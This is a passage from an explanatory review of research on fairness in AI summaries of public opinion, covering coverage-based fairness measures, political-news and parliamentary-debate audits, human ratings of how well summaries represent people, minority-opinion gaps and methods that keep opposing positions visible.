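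In a made-up set of twelve reviews, four praise A, four praise B, and the other four each make a different complaint (D, E, F or G). A six-sentence summary with two sentences each on A and B and one each on D and E is proportional, but it leaves out two of the four complaints. A summary with one sentence on each of the six points covers everything in the reviews but fails the proportional test, because only a third of its sentences are positive, compared with two thirds of the reviews.

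Li and colleagues therefore count how many reviews each sentence covers. Their measure for a single summary, Equal Coverage, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into simple claims, and a filter removes claims that repeat each other.
2. A second model estimates, for each review and each claim, the probability that the review supports the claim.
3. Averaging these probabilities over all claims and all reviews gives p, the overall coverage. Averaging over the reviews in group k alone gives pₖ.
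4. The score is the average gap between the two, EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − pₖ|, where K is the number of groups. Zero is perfectly fair.

In the example, the proportional summary has four different claims after repeats are removed. Each positive claim matches half the positive reviews, and each negative claim matches a quarter of the negative ones. Average coverage is therefore 0.25 for the positive reviews and 0.125 for the negative ones. Overall coverage is about 0.21, and EC is about 0.06. The summary without repetition covers both groups equally, at 0.167, so its EC is zero.

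Under this standard, 500 copies of one letter add very little to a summary, because a single sentence covers them all. A group whose members give many different reasons needs more sentences than a group whose members all give the same reason. As a result, the reader can't infer from the length of a passage how many people hold the view. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can indicate this with words such as "most" or "a few".

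A low average EC can still hide a bias. Suppose one system favors tenants by the same small amount in every summary, while another favors tenants half the time and landlords the other half. Their EC scores are equal, but only one of them has a systematic lean. Coverage Parity, the companion measure, is designed to catch this. For every document it takes the difference c between that document's coverage and the average for its own set, then averages c over all documents from group k in the whole collection. The score is

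CP = (1/K) × Σ |average c for group k|.

For the system that alternates, the differences cancel and CP is zero.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news articles, using 300 sets of documents from each of five collections. All the models gave too much weight to negative product reviews. In tweets, they favored left-leaning authors and supporters of a proposition, but in news they favored opponents and, mostly, right-leaning outlets. A fixed political preference would not produce that pattern, so something about the material, perhaps its length or style, must also matter.

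The paper's abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model. In the detailed results, Gemma 2 27B had the best EC and Llama 2 70B the best CP. Claude came third on EC and second on CP, so it leads only if the two rankings are combined. The paper gives less attention to a comparison with sentences picked at random from the sources. On all five collections, the random sentences had an average EC at least as good as that of every language model. This may be partly because a random sentence matches few other documents, which keeps coverage low for everybody and the gaps small. But the result suggests that the models' choice of what to include added to the imbalance.

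Human judgments give some support to the new measure, Equal Coverage. The researchers picked 25 summaries on which it disagreed with proportional representation, and asked annotators to read the reviews and judge whether each summary leaned positive or negative. The annotators' judgments were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases and to proportional representation in 8.

### Political news and the size of the model

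The most detailed recent audit, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), covers news. It uses 742 complete articles about 181 events, with at least one left, one center and one right article for each event. The labels come from ratings of the articles' publishers by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarized each event from a plain instruction that didn't mention fairness. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

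The study used five measures, because a summary can be fair in one respect and unfair in another.

| Measure | What it compares | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fairness | Gap between the largest and smallest share of sentences that sound left, center or right | lower |
| Ratio fairness | Distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary | lower |
| Neutralization | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | higher |
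| Entity coverage | Share of the people, places and organizations in the articles that the summary mentions | higher |
| Entity sentiment | Distance between the tone towards the main people or organizations in the articles and in the summary | lower |

The Wasserstein distance, used for ratio fairness, measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into another. Suppose the articles are a third left, a third center and a third right, and the summary is 15 percent left, 20 percent center and 65 percent right. To match the summary, about 18 percentage points of the articles' mix have to move from left to center and about 32 from center to right, for a distance of 0.50. The gap for equal fairness is also 0.50 (65 percent minus 15 percent).

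Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models were generally the fairest. The table compares the medium-sized model they preferred in each family with the largest.

| Model | Equal fairness (lower is better) | Ratio fairness (lower) | Neutralization (higher) | Entity coverage (higher) | Entity sentiment (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
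| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The medium-sized model did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often by a hundredth or two. The evidence for medium-sized models is good for Llama but weak for Qwen, whose largest model was the best of its family on equal fairness and neutralization and the worst on ratio fairness. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model led its family on four measures and came last on ratio fairness. It is safer to conclude from these numbers that larger models aren't reliably better than to conclude that medium-sized models are best.

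The audit does not establish why the largest models did no better than smaller ones. One clue is that they also scored lower on ordinary measures of quality. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that resembled the articles less than those of the 7-billion-parameter model, and its summaries were shorter than those of smaller Qwen models, which leaves less room for names. It's also unclear why size alone should help. A larger model may follow instructions better, but the models here were told only to write a comprehensive summary, not a balanced one.

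Some of the differences may come from the measuring tools. About three quarters of the events had only three or four articles, so many had an equal mix of articles to begin with, and a summary that treated the three categories equally should have passed both equal and ratio fairness. Yet Gemma's 12-billion and Qwen's 72-billion model did best in their families on one measure and worst on the other. Both measures use the same classifier, which is trained to recognize political leaning, but they use it differently. Equal fairness uses its label for each sentence, while ratio fairness uses its rating of the whole summary and treats its confidence in each label as that label's share. The classifier might confidently label a carefully neutral summary as centrist, which would count as a large departure from an even mix. Both models also wrote the most neutral sentences in their families, which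 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The same doubt applies to the study's most striking result. When the researchers gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles, all 13 produced too little centrist text, with only 4 to 22 percent of the output counted as centrist, where an even split would give 33 percent. Gemma's largest model produced 66 percent right-leaning text and Qwen's smallest 54 percent left-leaning text. But the labels for the articles came from the publishers' ratings and those for the summaries from the classifier. If the classifier seldom recognizes centrist writing, even a perfect summary would seem to neglect the center. Running the classifier on the original articles would help to settle this.

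A misleading summary can also score well on measures of tone. In one of the study's examples, Rudy Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, objects to the jailing of Trump's former campaign chairman Paul Manafort by saying, "You put a guy in jail if he's trying to kill witnesses". The summary says he criticizes the judge's decision. This wording tones down what Giuliani said, but it makes the summary more neutral than the articles, with 44 percent of sentences neutral against 38 percent.

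*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, from July 2026, reports a more optimistic result. Less bias helps a reader who wants the facts of an event, but a summary that removes the slant omits part of what a reader needs to know about a partisan newspaper's argument. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) faces a related difficulty. It had models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets and measured how closely these resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The models differed significantly, but the paper notes that a summary may resemble both kinds of coverage because it captures the event well.

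### Speakers who disappear from a debate

A group's share of the text does not show whether the summary attributes views to the right people. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) show in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* how badly standard measures can miss such errors. In their example, John strongly supports more spending on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this debate with BERTScore, first by comparing the whole summary with the whole debate and then speaker by speaker.

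| Summary | Whole text | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct, but in other words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When summaries are scored as a whole, one that wrongly has Paul supporting the doughnuts beats a correct paraphrase, because it contains nearly the same words as the debate. For the speaker-by-speaker score, a language model reads only the summary and writes down what it reveals about each person. The researchers then compare that with what the person said. On this score, the correct paraphrase narrowly beats the two bad summaries.

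They applied the method to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, using summaries by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a model received a whole debate at once, how well it represented speakers depended on when they had spoken. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small open models favored those at the end and entirely ignored many in the middle. Order had only a mild effect on GPT-5's summaries. Huang and colleagues found no effect of order in any of 195 statistical tests in their news audit, but their models had about four articles to read, whereas the debates averaged 25 speeches and are a closer match for a pile of a hundred letters.

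Language mattered too, though less than order. The Claude models represented speeches in languages other than English less accurately, even when they worked from the Parliament's official English translations. They also included more of what left-of-center parties had said. This gap arose because the models left out parts of other parties' speeches, not because they invented positions for them, so a member who checked only what the summary said about her would find few errors.

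### Prompting and training for fairness

Cunningham and colleagues found that adding the instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the advantage of speaking early or late in any of the five models, and it made GPT-5's summaries represent the earliest speakers less accurately. Breaking the task into steps worked better. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combined the speeches heading by heading, and finally wrote the full text. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models but did not remove the gaps between languages and parties.

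Other prompts have had small or mixed effects. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions, the share of unfair summaries fell from 51 to 47 percent for the Claritin tweets and from 73 to 67 percent for the election tweets, but barely changed for Yelp reviews. The shortfalls in the Claritin summaries, which had been about equal for men and women, became less even. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) had models work out how frequent each opinion was before writing the summary. The idea comes from research finding that people make fewer statistical mistakes when they reason with frequencies. The method made the summaries fairer, especially those of larger models.

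Huang and colleagues tried four prompts in their news audit. One gave an instruction to avoid bias, one told the model that it was an unbiased assistant, one listed steps such as identifying each side's viewpoint, and one supplied every publisher's name and political leaning. The list of steps gave the steadiest improvement, but no prompt helped everywhere. None of them much improved the tone towards particular people, and the summaries tended to mention slightly fewer people and organizations than before. The prompt with the publishers' details reduced quality the most. The researchers also used the largest model in each family as a language model judge, which scores texts in place of people, and had it choose the fairest of the summaries written by all the models in its family. This improved equal fairness for Llama, changed almost nothing for Qwen, and made most measures worse for Gemma.

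Training goes further than prompting because it changes the model itself. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) introduces FairPO, a training method that needs no human examples of fair summaries. The model summarizes a set of documents, and a program identifies the groups with the most and least excess coverage. The model then writes two more summaries, each after the program has removed a few documents from one of those groups. The summaries with the best and worst Equal Coverage scores form a pair, and the model is trained to prefer the better one. Training gives more weight to pairs that would correct the model's usual bias.

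| Model | EC before | EC after | CP before | CP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

Lower scores are fairer in all columns. The systematic lean, CP, fell by 62 to 73 percent, but the imbalance in the average summary, EC, fell by only 12 to 21 percent. The trained models still wrote lopsided summaries, but they favored the same group less consistently. That would help a website that summarizes thousands of products much more than a council that gets one summary of one set of letters.

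Training did not noticeably harm quality, according to a language model judge. The same judge strongly preferred Gemma's original summaries to those written with a fairness prompt, so the prompt gave that model's summaries some balance but considerably lowered their judged quality. Some of the improvement from training is to be expected, because the researchers scored the models on the same measures they had trained them to improve. They also asked annotators to compare 30 pairs of summaries, one from FairPO and one from a simpler training method. The annotators found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in 9, an encouraging result from a small test.

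### A balanced summary that both sides would reject

Even a model that did perfectly on coverage could write a summary that misrepresents everyone. Suppose the council receives this text about the hundred letters:

> Residents are worried that rents have risen faster than wages, and that landlords' costs are growing by more than 3 percent a year. They expect a cap on rent rises to make it safer to ask for repairs, but also to leave no money for them.

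The summary contains four claims. Two appear in every tenant's letter, and the other two appear in every landlord's. Coverage is 0.5 for tenants, for landlords and overall, so the Equal Coverage score is zero, the best possible. The summary also passes the proportional representation test. Each side gets half of the text, and with the 0.8 tolerance, tenants need only 48 percent and landlords 32 percent.

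Both sides would still object. A tenant would read that she expects the cap to leave no money for repairs, which is the landlords' argument. A landlord would read that he thinks a cap would make repairs easier to ask for, which he never said. The council would see a false consensus, since neither side has conceded anything.

The fault is in the words "residents" and "they", which coverage measures don't account for. This leniency is necessary because if a single letter could not support a claim about "residents", hardly any ordinary summary would get credit for covering anything. Replacing "residents" and "they" with "tenants" and "landlords" in the right places would make the summary accurate without changing its score. The vague sentence about fair and affordable housing for everyone could also get a perfect zero, since it covers both sides equally well or equally badly.

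Cunningham and colleagues' method would do better, because anyone who tried to work out the landlords' position from this text would get it wrong. The method requires a record of who said what, which is easy to get in a parliament and harder with anonymous comments. Even group labels can be crude, since a publisher's rating is a poor guide to a particular article, and a landlord may have more in common with his tenants than with other landlords.

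*When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes a different check for public comments on US regulations, where officials may rely on a model's reading of comments they have not read themselves. Several models interpreted 1,260 comments on what food shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits, and the researchers used the disagreements between models to examine the interpretation more closely. Disagreement is a useful warning, but this check can miss errors that all the models share. For example, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that, across ten topics, every model it tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

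## Ratings by people who hold the opinions

Only the people who hold an opinion can tell whether a summary describes it correctly. The largest attempt to ask them is DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings that Zhu, Yang and colleagues built for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. The paper reports that every model represented minority opinions less well, but this finding is not based on ratings by people in the minority.

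### 4,500 raters and 750 summaries

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions, and each person wrote an opinion. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life or how to improve tipping.

Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, starting with ten opinions at a time. The researchers recruited another 4,500 people to judge the summaries, six for each. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy, and compared it with a second summary on the same four points. For representativeness, 1 meant that the summary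 ignored the rater's view, 3 that it had the main idea but left gaps, and 5 that it included everything.

The raters judged summaries of opinions that other people had written. If a landlord rates a summary of ten letters that all happen to come from tenants, he will rightly find his view missing, even if the summary is faithful. A low rating can therefore reflect the sample rather than the model, especially when the sample is small. The design is still useful because a council also wants to know about residents who never wrote in, and the raters can stand in for them. But the raters can't report that the model distorted their words, because it wasn't summarizing anything they had written.

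Approving a summary for policy use doesn't mean agreeing with it. An opponent of tariffs might approve a summary that accurately says most people support tariffs, or reject it because she dislikes what officials would do with it.

### A small model that predicts the ratings

Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare 18 models on samples of 10 to 300 opinions and to score each summary against every opinion in its sample. That takes at least about 700,000 scores, far too many for human raters, so they trained a scoring model, DeliberationJudge, on 80 percent of the human ratings and kept the rest for testing. The model is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model built to analyze text rather than write it. DeliberationJudge receives the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would score the summary on the four points.

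The predictions run from 0 to 1, but a rating of 1 does not become 0, nor a rating of 5 a 1. The researchers spread the results of the comparisons over a wider range, from −1 to 7, and then rescaled everything together:

score = (rating + 1) / 8.

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. Each additional rating point adds only 0.125, so differences between scores are larger than they look. The conversion is only approximate for predictions, because the model learned from ratings and comparisons together.

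GPT-5 Mini had the highest average score, 0.622, and the smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest, 0.550. These scores correspond to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.008 of GPT-5 Mini. Scores improved as the samples grew to about 100 opinions and then leveled off. An opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference for the two models the researchers checked, whereas early speakers often fared better in the parliamentary debates.

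The order of the top models deserves little weight. For the five models that people had also rated, the scoring model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representativeness. With only five models, a random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six.

### How well automatic judges match people

DeliberationJudge's overall correlation with people's individual ratings was about 0.48. The best general language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20 when given the same instructions as the human raters. General models did better when the prompt included a few rated examples, as the table shows.

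| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge, original ten questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 with five examples, original questions | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five examples, original questions | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| DeliberationJudge, two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

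A correlation of 0.47 means that the predictions account for about 22% of the variation in people's ratings. Part of the rest may be impossible to predict, because two people with the same opinion can rate the same summary differently. Each combination of opinion and summary has only one human rating, so nobody knows how accurate a judge could be.

The last row matters most to a council, because its question is unlikely to be one of the ten. The researchers collected new opinions and ratings about banning phones in schools and about flexible working, and the scoring model's correlations fell by 40 to 90 percent. A much larger model, GPT-4.1, also did worse on the new questions after the same training. One possible reason is that the original test was fairly easy, because the scoring model could do well partly by memorizing which summaries people liked. Six people rated each summary, and the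 researchers split the ratings at random between training and test, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with other people's ratings.

Newer general models still give conflicting verdicts about whom a text represents. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of writing a joint statement on their platform of the same name, where AI agents give opinions on behalf of their users. Two language model judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each agent's opinion and its user's profile and decided which of two statements represented the agent better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same. The GPT judge chose a statement written with an instruction to be specific over the standard version in 26 percent of cases, and the Claude judge did so in 87 percent.

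Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognize the specific statement as theirs. Only the GPT judge's verdicts support that, and the average of the two judges slightly favors the specific statement. Both judges ranked the same method first, so such scores may still be good enough to find a clear winner. But if only one model has judged that a summary represents people well, the result may depend on which model was used.

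### Two kinds of minority opinion

To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives, and had the models summarize each set of 1,000 together. They defined a minority in two ways.

The first way of identifying the minority was to ask respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said yes counted as the minority, and those who said no or weren't sure counted as everyone else.

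The second used only the text. A program converted each opinion into 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together. It sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, and then looked within each group for opinions with few close neighbors. Its measure, the local outlier factor, is roughly

(average density around the 20 nearest neighbors) / (density around the opinion itself),

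where density is one divided by the average distance to the nearest opinions. If an opinion is 0.4 away from its neighbors, and they are only 0.2 away from theirs, the factor is 2. On tariffs, the tenth of each group with the highest factors counted as the minority.

The scoring model then predicted how well each summary represented each opinion. The gap is the average score of the other opinions minus the average score of the minority opinions. The last column shows the gap converted to points on the raters' 1-to-5 scale.

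| Minority | Question | Gap | In rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | AI | about 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Opinions with few close neighbors | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Opinions with few close neighbors | AI | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Opinions with few close neighbors | All ten, 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.3 |
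| Opinions picked at random | All ten, 300 opinions each | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The random group is a control. A minority's average could differ from the rest by chance because it is a smaller group, but randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Across the ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 in every model, so a council could not avoid it by switching models.

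The two definitions mostly identify different people. Fewer than 10 percent of the opinions flagged by either method were flagged by both. The paper also reports an "intersection rate" of 1.8 percent for tariffs. If this is a share of all 1,000 respondents, then 18 people were in both minorities, which had about 110 members each. Two random groups of that size would share about 12 people, so feeling outnumbered had very little to do with holding an unusual opinion.

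One respondent who felt in the minority was unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, though many others wrote much the same. Another liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Few others made this argument, but the respondent didn't feel outnumbered. A third used AI for help with brewing kombucha, a detail that a summary of how AI has changed American life can leave out without being unfair to anyone.

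Neither definition fits the forty landlords. The program sorts opinions by stance before it looks for unusual ones, so a landlord who opposed the cap for the usual reasons would count as part of the majority. People's own answers depend on what they believe about everyone else, and some landlords might well think most residents agree with them. The gaps therefore show how summaries treat people who feel outnumbered and people with rare arguments, but not how summaries treat the smaller side of a dispute.

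### How much a gap of 0.04 matters

A gap of 0.3 rating points may be more serious than it sounds, because an average doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The gap would arise if three in ten minority members moved down one step, for example from "mostly represented" to "partially represented", which would be a mild loss of detail. It would also arise if one in ten moved down three steps, from "mostly represented" to "not represented", which would mean that the summary had left out some people's views altogether.

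For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were 0.05 to 0.1 apart on representativeness. Having an unusual opinion therefore lowers the representativeness rating a person gives by between a third and three quarters as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

Some gap is also unavoidable, because a one-page summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every rare argument, and including more of them would leave less room for the common ones. The largest gap, up to 0.08 for people who felt outnumbered on tariffs, is harder to justify this way, because many of them held fairly ordinary views. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people were easier to overlook because there were few of them on this question, and that people who feel outnumbered tend to write less confidently or clearly.

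All of these figures are predictions and could be wrong in either direction. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to stay close to the average, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are. But it might also predict low ratings from people with unusual opinions because its training data contained few such opinions, which would create a gap that real people wouldn't report. The random control can't rule this out, since randomly chosen opinions are mostly ordinary. The 4,500 human raters all wrote an opinion before rating, so running the same search for unusual opinions on their texts would show whether people with rare views really gave lower ratings.

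### When readers find a summary fair

*Fairness for Whom?*, by Shandilya and colleagues, tested whether readers notice when a summary favors one group. The researchers used 50 tweets about the 2016 US election, split almost equally among pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral, and 50 about the MeToo movement, half by men and half by women. From these they made 21 summaries of 15 tweets each, ranging from balanced to completely one-sided. Six annotators, who couldn't see who had written the tweets, first listed every distinct opinion in the two sets and then judged how fair each summary was.

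The annotators' judgments of the election summaries matched the formal measure well. Most found the lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair. Their judgments of the MeToo summaries didn't match the measure, and the reasons they gave explain why. For the election summaries, about three quarters of the reasons mentioned both political groups and opinions, because a tweet about Trump or Clinton usually reveals its author's side. For MeToo, 69 percent of the reasons concerned only how opinions were represented. Readers couldn't tell men's tweets from women's, so a summary with too few tweets by women didn't seem unfair to them.

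This is a problem for anyone who relies on readers to catch bias. A council would probably notice if a summary left out the landlords, because "no cap" is recognizably a landlord's position. It would be much less likely to notice that the summary left out older tenants if their letters read like everyone else's. Whether that matters depends on why the group counts. If older tenants have the same opinions as younger ones, the council loses little information, but those tenants might still reasonably want their letters included.

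The study can't show whether readers prefer equal space for each side or space in proportion to its numbers, because the tweets were evenly balanced and both standards would divide the space in nearly the same way. With sixty tenants and forty landlords, equal space would give tenants half the summary, and proportional space would give them 60%.

The researchers also tested ROUGE, the usual measure of summary quality, which counts the words a summary shares with summaries made by people. ROUGE scores had a correlation of between 0.51 and 0.64 with the share of annotators who found a summary very fair. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about as well as one with six of each.

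They then built a measure from the annotators' own lists of opinions. Each annotator scored how well a summary represented each opinion, from −1 for absent to 1 for complete. The researchers averaged these scores and calculated how unequal the averages were using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The result had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.94 with the share of annotators who called a summary very unfair. This correlation is strong, but it partly shows that the annotators were self-consistent, because the same six people made both sets of judgments.

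### Letting people check their own words

People can check summaries of their own comments for misquotations that raters with similar opinions might miss. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), by the UK housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, describes a planning consultation in Greater Cambridge, England, in which a tool summarizes each comment as the respondent submits it. The respondent can amend the summary before it goes to the councils. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of respondents opted out of AI summaries in the latest consultation, and that staff analyzed their comments by hand.

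A right to make corrections only helps if people use it. On Habermolt, users can inspect and edit any opinion their agent has submitted, and a weekly email points them to the one most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. This is weak evidence that the agents were getting everything right. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions based on an interview about the topic were more varied, though there were only 33.

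Habermolt's users were mostly absent when their agents wrote. In a much larger experiment, people read and approved the text, but the results were little better. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. A language model wrote its own version of each paragraph from the writer's paragraph, their notes or just a number for how strongly they agreed. The writers then had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

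Writers changed the AI version only 23 percent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales of 0 to 100, when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

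The differences were smaller, but did not disappear, when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph, which is the closest task to summarizing a letter. Warning people about the differences did not reliably change how often they edited the text. The researchers reduced the exaggeration by more than half by having a program choose among several drafts, but then fewer people preferred the AI version (49 percent, compared with 59 percent without the program).

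Some writers may have been right, and their own paragraphs may have undersold their views. The researchers measured distortion against the impression people's own writing gave, not against what those people really thought. They also tested rewritten paragraphs of about the same length, not summaries. Still, a landlord who approves a sentence about himself may do so because it sounds reasonable. A better check would also ask another person to read the sentence and say what the landlord wants, then ask the landlord whether that person got it right.

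People also want a say in how their opinions become one text. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes the unease of practitioners when organizers of citizens' assemblies give a model the transcripts and hand the result back to members as "what you said". The practitioners compare it to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues would rather have a facilitator check a first draft and the group revise it together. A tenant and a landlord could then correct each other's descriptions as well as their own, though this is hard to do with a hundred people who only wrote letters.

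People may not feel heard even when their views are reported accurately. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. When an AI passed on the junior member's views, the seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. The juniors took part more, but they felt ignored and were less satisfied.

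## Tests of methods that keep opposing positions visible

A summary of opinions can avoid stating a position that nobody holds by saying who thinks what. Language models don't reliably do this when simply told to summarize several documents, so researchers have tried to build it into the procedure. Some methods produce a separate summary for each side. Others sort the positions into an outline or a table and then produce a single text from it.

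### Pairs of opposing sentences

Kim and Zhai (2009), in *Generating Comparative Summaries of Contradictory Opinions in Text*, started with product reviews that people had already divided into positive and negative sentences. A shopper could read separate lists of praise and complaints about a music player's battery without learning why owners disagreed. Kim and Zhai's program therefore looked for pairs of sentences, one from each list, about the same thing. In one pair, an owner imagines that the player would run for well over 12 hours at low volume if nobody touched it, and another gets 6 hours with medium use of the buttons. The two sentences hardly contradict each other, because they describe different ways of using the player.

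The program looks for the set of pairs, S, with the highest value of

λ × r(S) + (1 − λ) × c(S).

The first part, r, measures how well the chosen sentences represent all the others on their side. The second part, c, measures how similar the two sentences in each pair are after the program removes adjectives and negations. "The battery life is long" and "the battery life is short" then become identical, so they make a perfect pair. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. In a typical run, 54 percent of the program's pairs matched pairings by human annotators, compared with an overlap of only 47 percent between the two annotators' own pairings.

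A year later, Paul, Zhai and Girju (2010) applied the idea to politics in *Summarizing Contrastive Viewpoints in Opinionated Text*. They used 948 answers from a telephone survey about the US healthcare bill and produced both sentence pairs and a separate list of sentences for each side. Their program simulates a reader who moves between similar sentences and sometimes has to cross to the other side. The summary uses the sentences this reader would visit most often. One pair matches a supporter's "cost of healthcare is so high" with an opponent's "high costs". The supporter presumably means the cost of the existing system and the opponent means the cost of the bill, but someone who saw only the pair could think they agreed, as with the repairs in the rent dispute.

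Pairing also changes which opinions appear, because people who disagree often care about different things. Paul and colleagues compare their summaries to a live debate, in which each side has to answer the other's points. In the rent dispute, the best pair would be the two predictions about repairs. The landlords' letters contain no counterpart to the tenants' point about wages, so a program that rewards pairs would rank the tenants' main reason lower.

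In the survey results, when the program gave equal weight to hops within a side and hops between sides, each side's summary shared slightly more words with the other side's reasons (a score of 0.43) than with its own (0.42). Without hops between sides, the scores were 0.24 for the other side's reasons and 0.35 for its own. Including these hops improved each summary's match with its own side's reasons, but made the summaries harder to tell apart.

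In that test the program was told which side each person was on. When it had to infer the side from the wording, its best version sorted an average of 69 percent of the survey answers correctly, even though Paul and colleagues counted only the answers it classified with confidence. It did better with editorials about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, at 84 percent, perhaps because professional writers express themselves more clearly than people answering a survey by phone.

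### One summary for the left and one for the right

Language models made it possible to write a new summary for each side instead of copying sentences. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built PoliSum to test this. It draws on The Flip Side, a US publication that collects political commentary and summarizes each side's view in one sentence. PoliSum covers 907 issues, with about ten passages on each, roughly half from each side. A model receives all the passages on an issue without labels and has to write one sentence about the left's view and another about the right's.

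Unlike pairs, this format can show readers what each side wants to talk about even when the sides don't address the same point. According to The Flip Side's own summaries of a Hollywood strike, the left supports the strikers because AI will soon threaten workers in many industries, while the right blames Hollywood's troubles on its embrace of leftist politics. A program looking for pairs would probably have rejected these two sentences because they don't answer each other.

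Deas and McKeown tested 11 models with automatic scores. Six political science students also rated summaries from three of the models and from The Flip Side, 80 from each source. The students used five four-point scales to judge whether a summary had the right target, the right attitude towards it and the right strength of feeling, whether the passages supported its reasons, and whether it showed how far the writers on that side agreed with each other.

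| Written by | Target | Attitude | Strength | Agreement within the side | Reasons | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Flip Side | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 40 |

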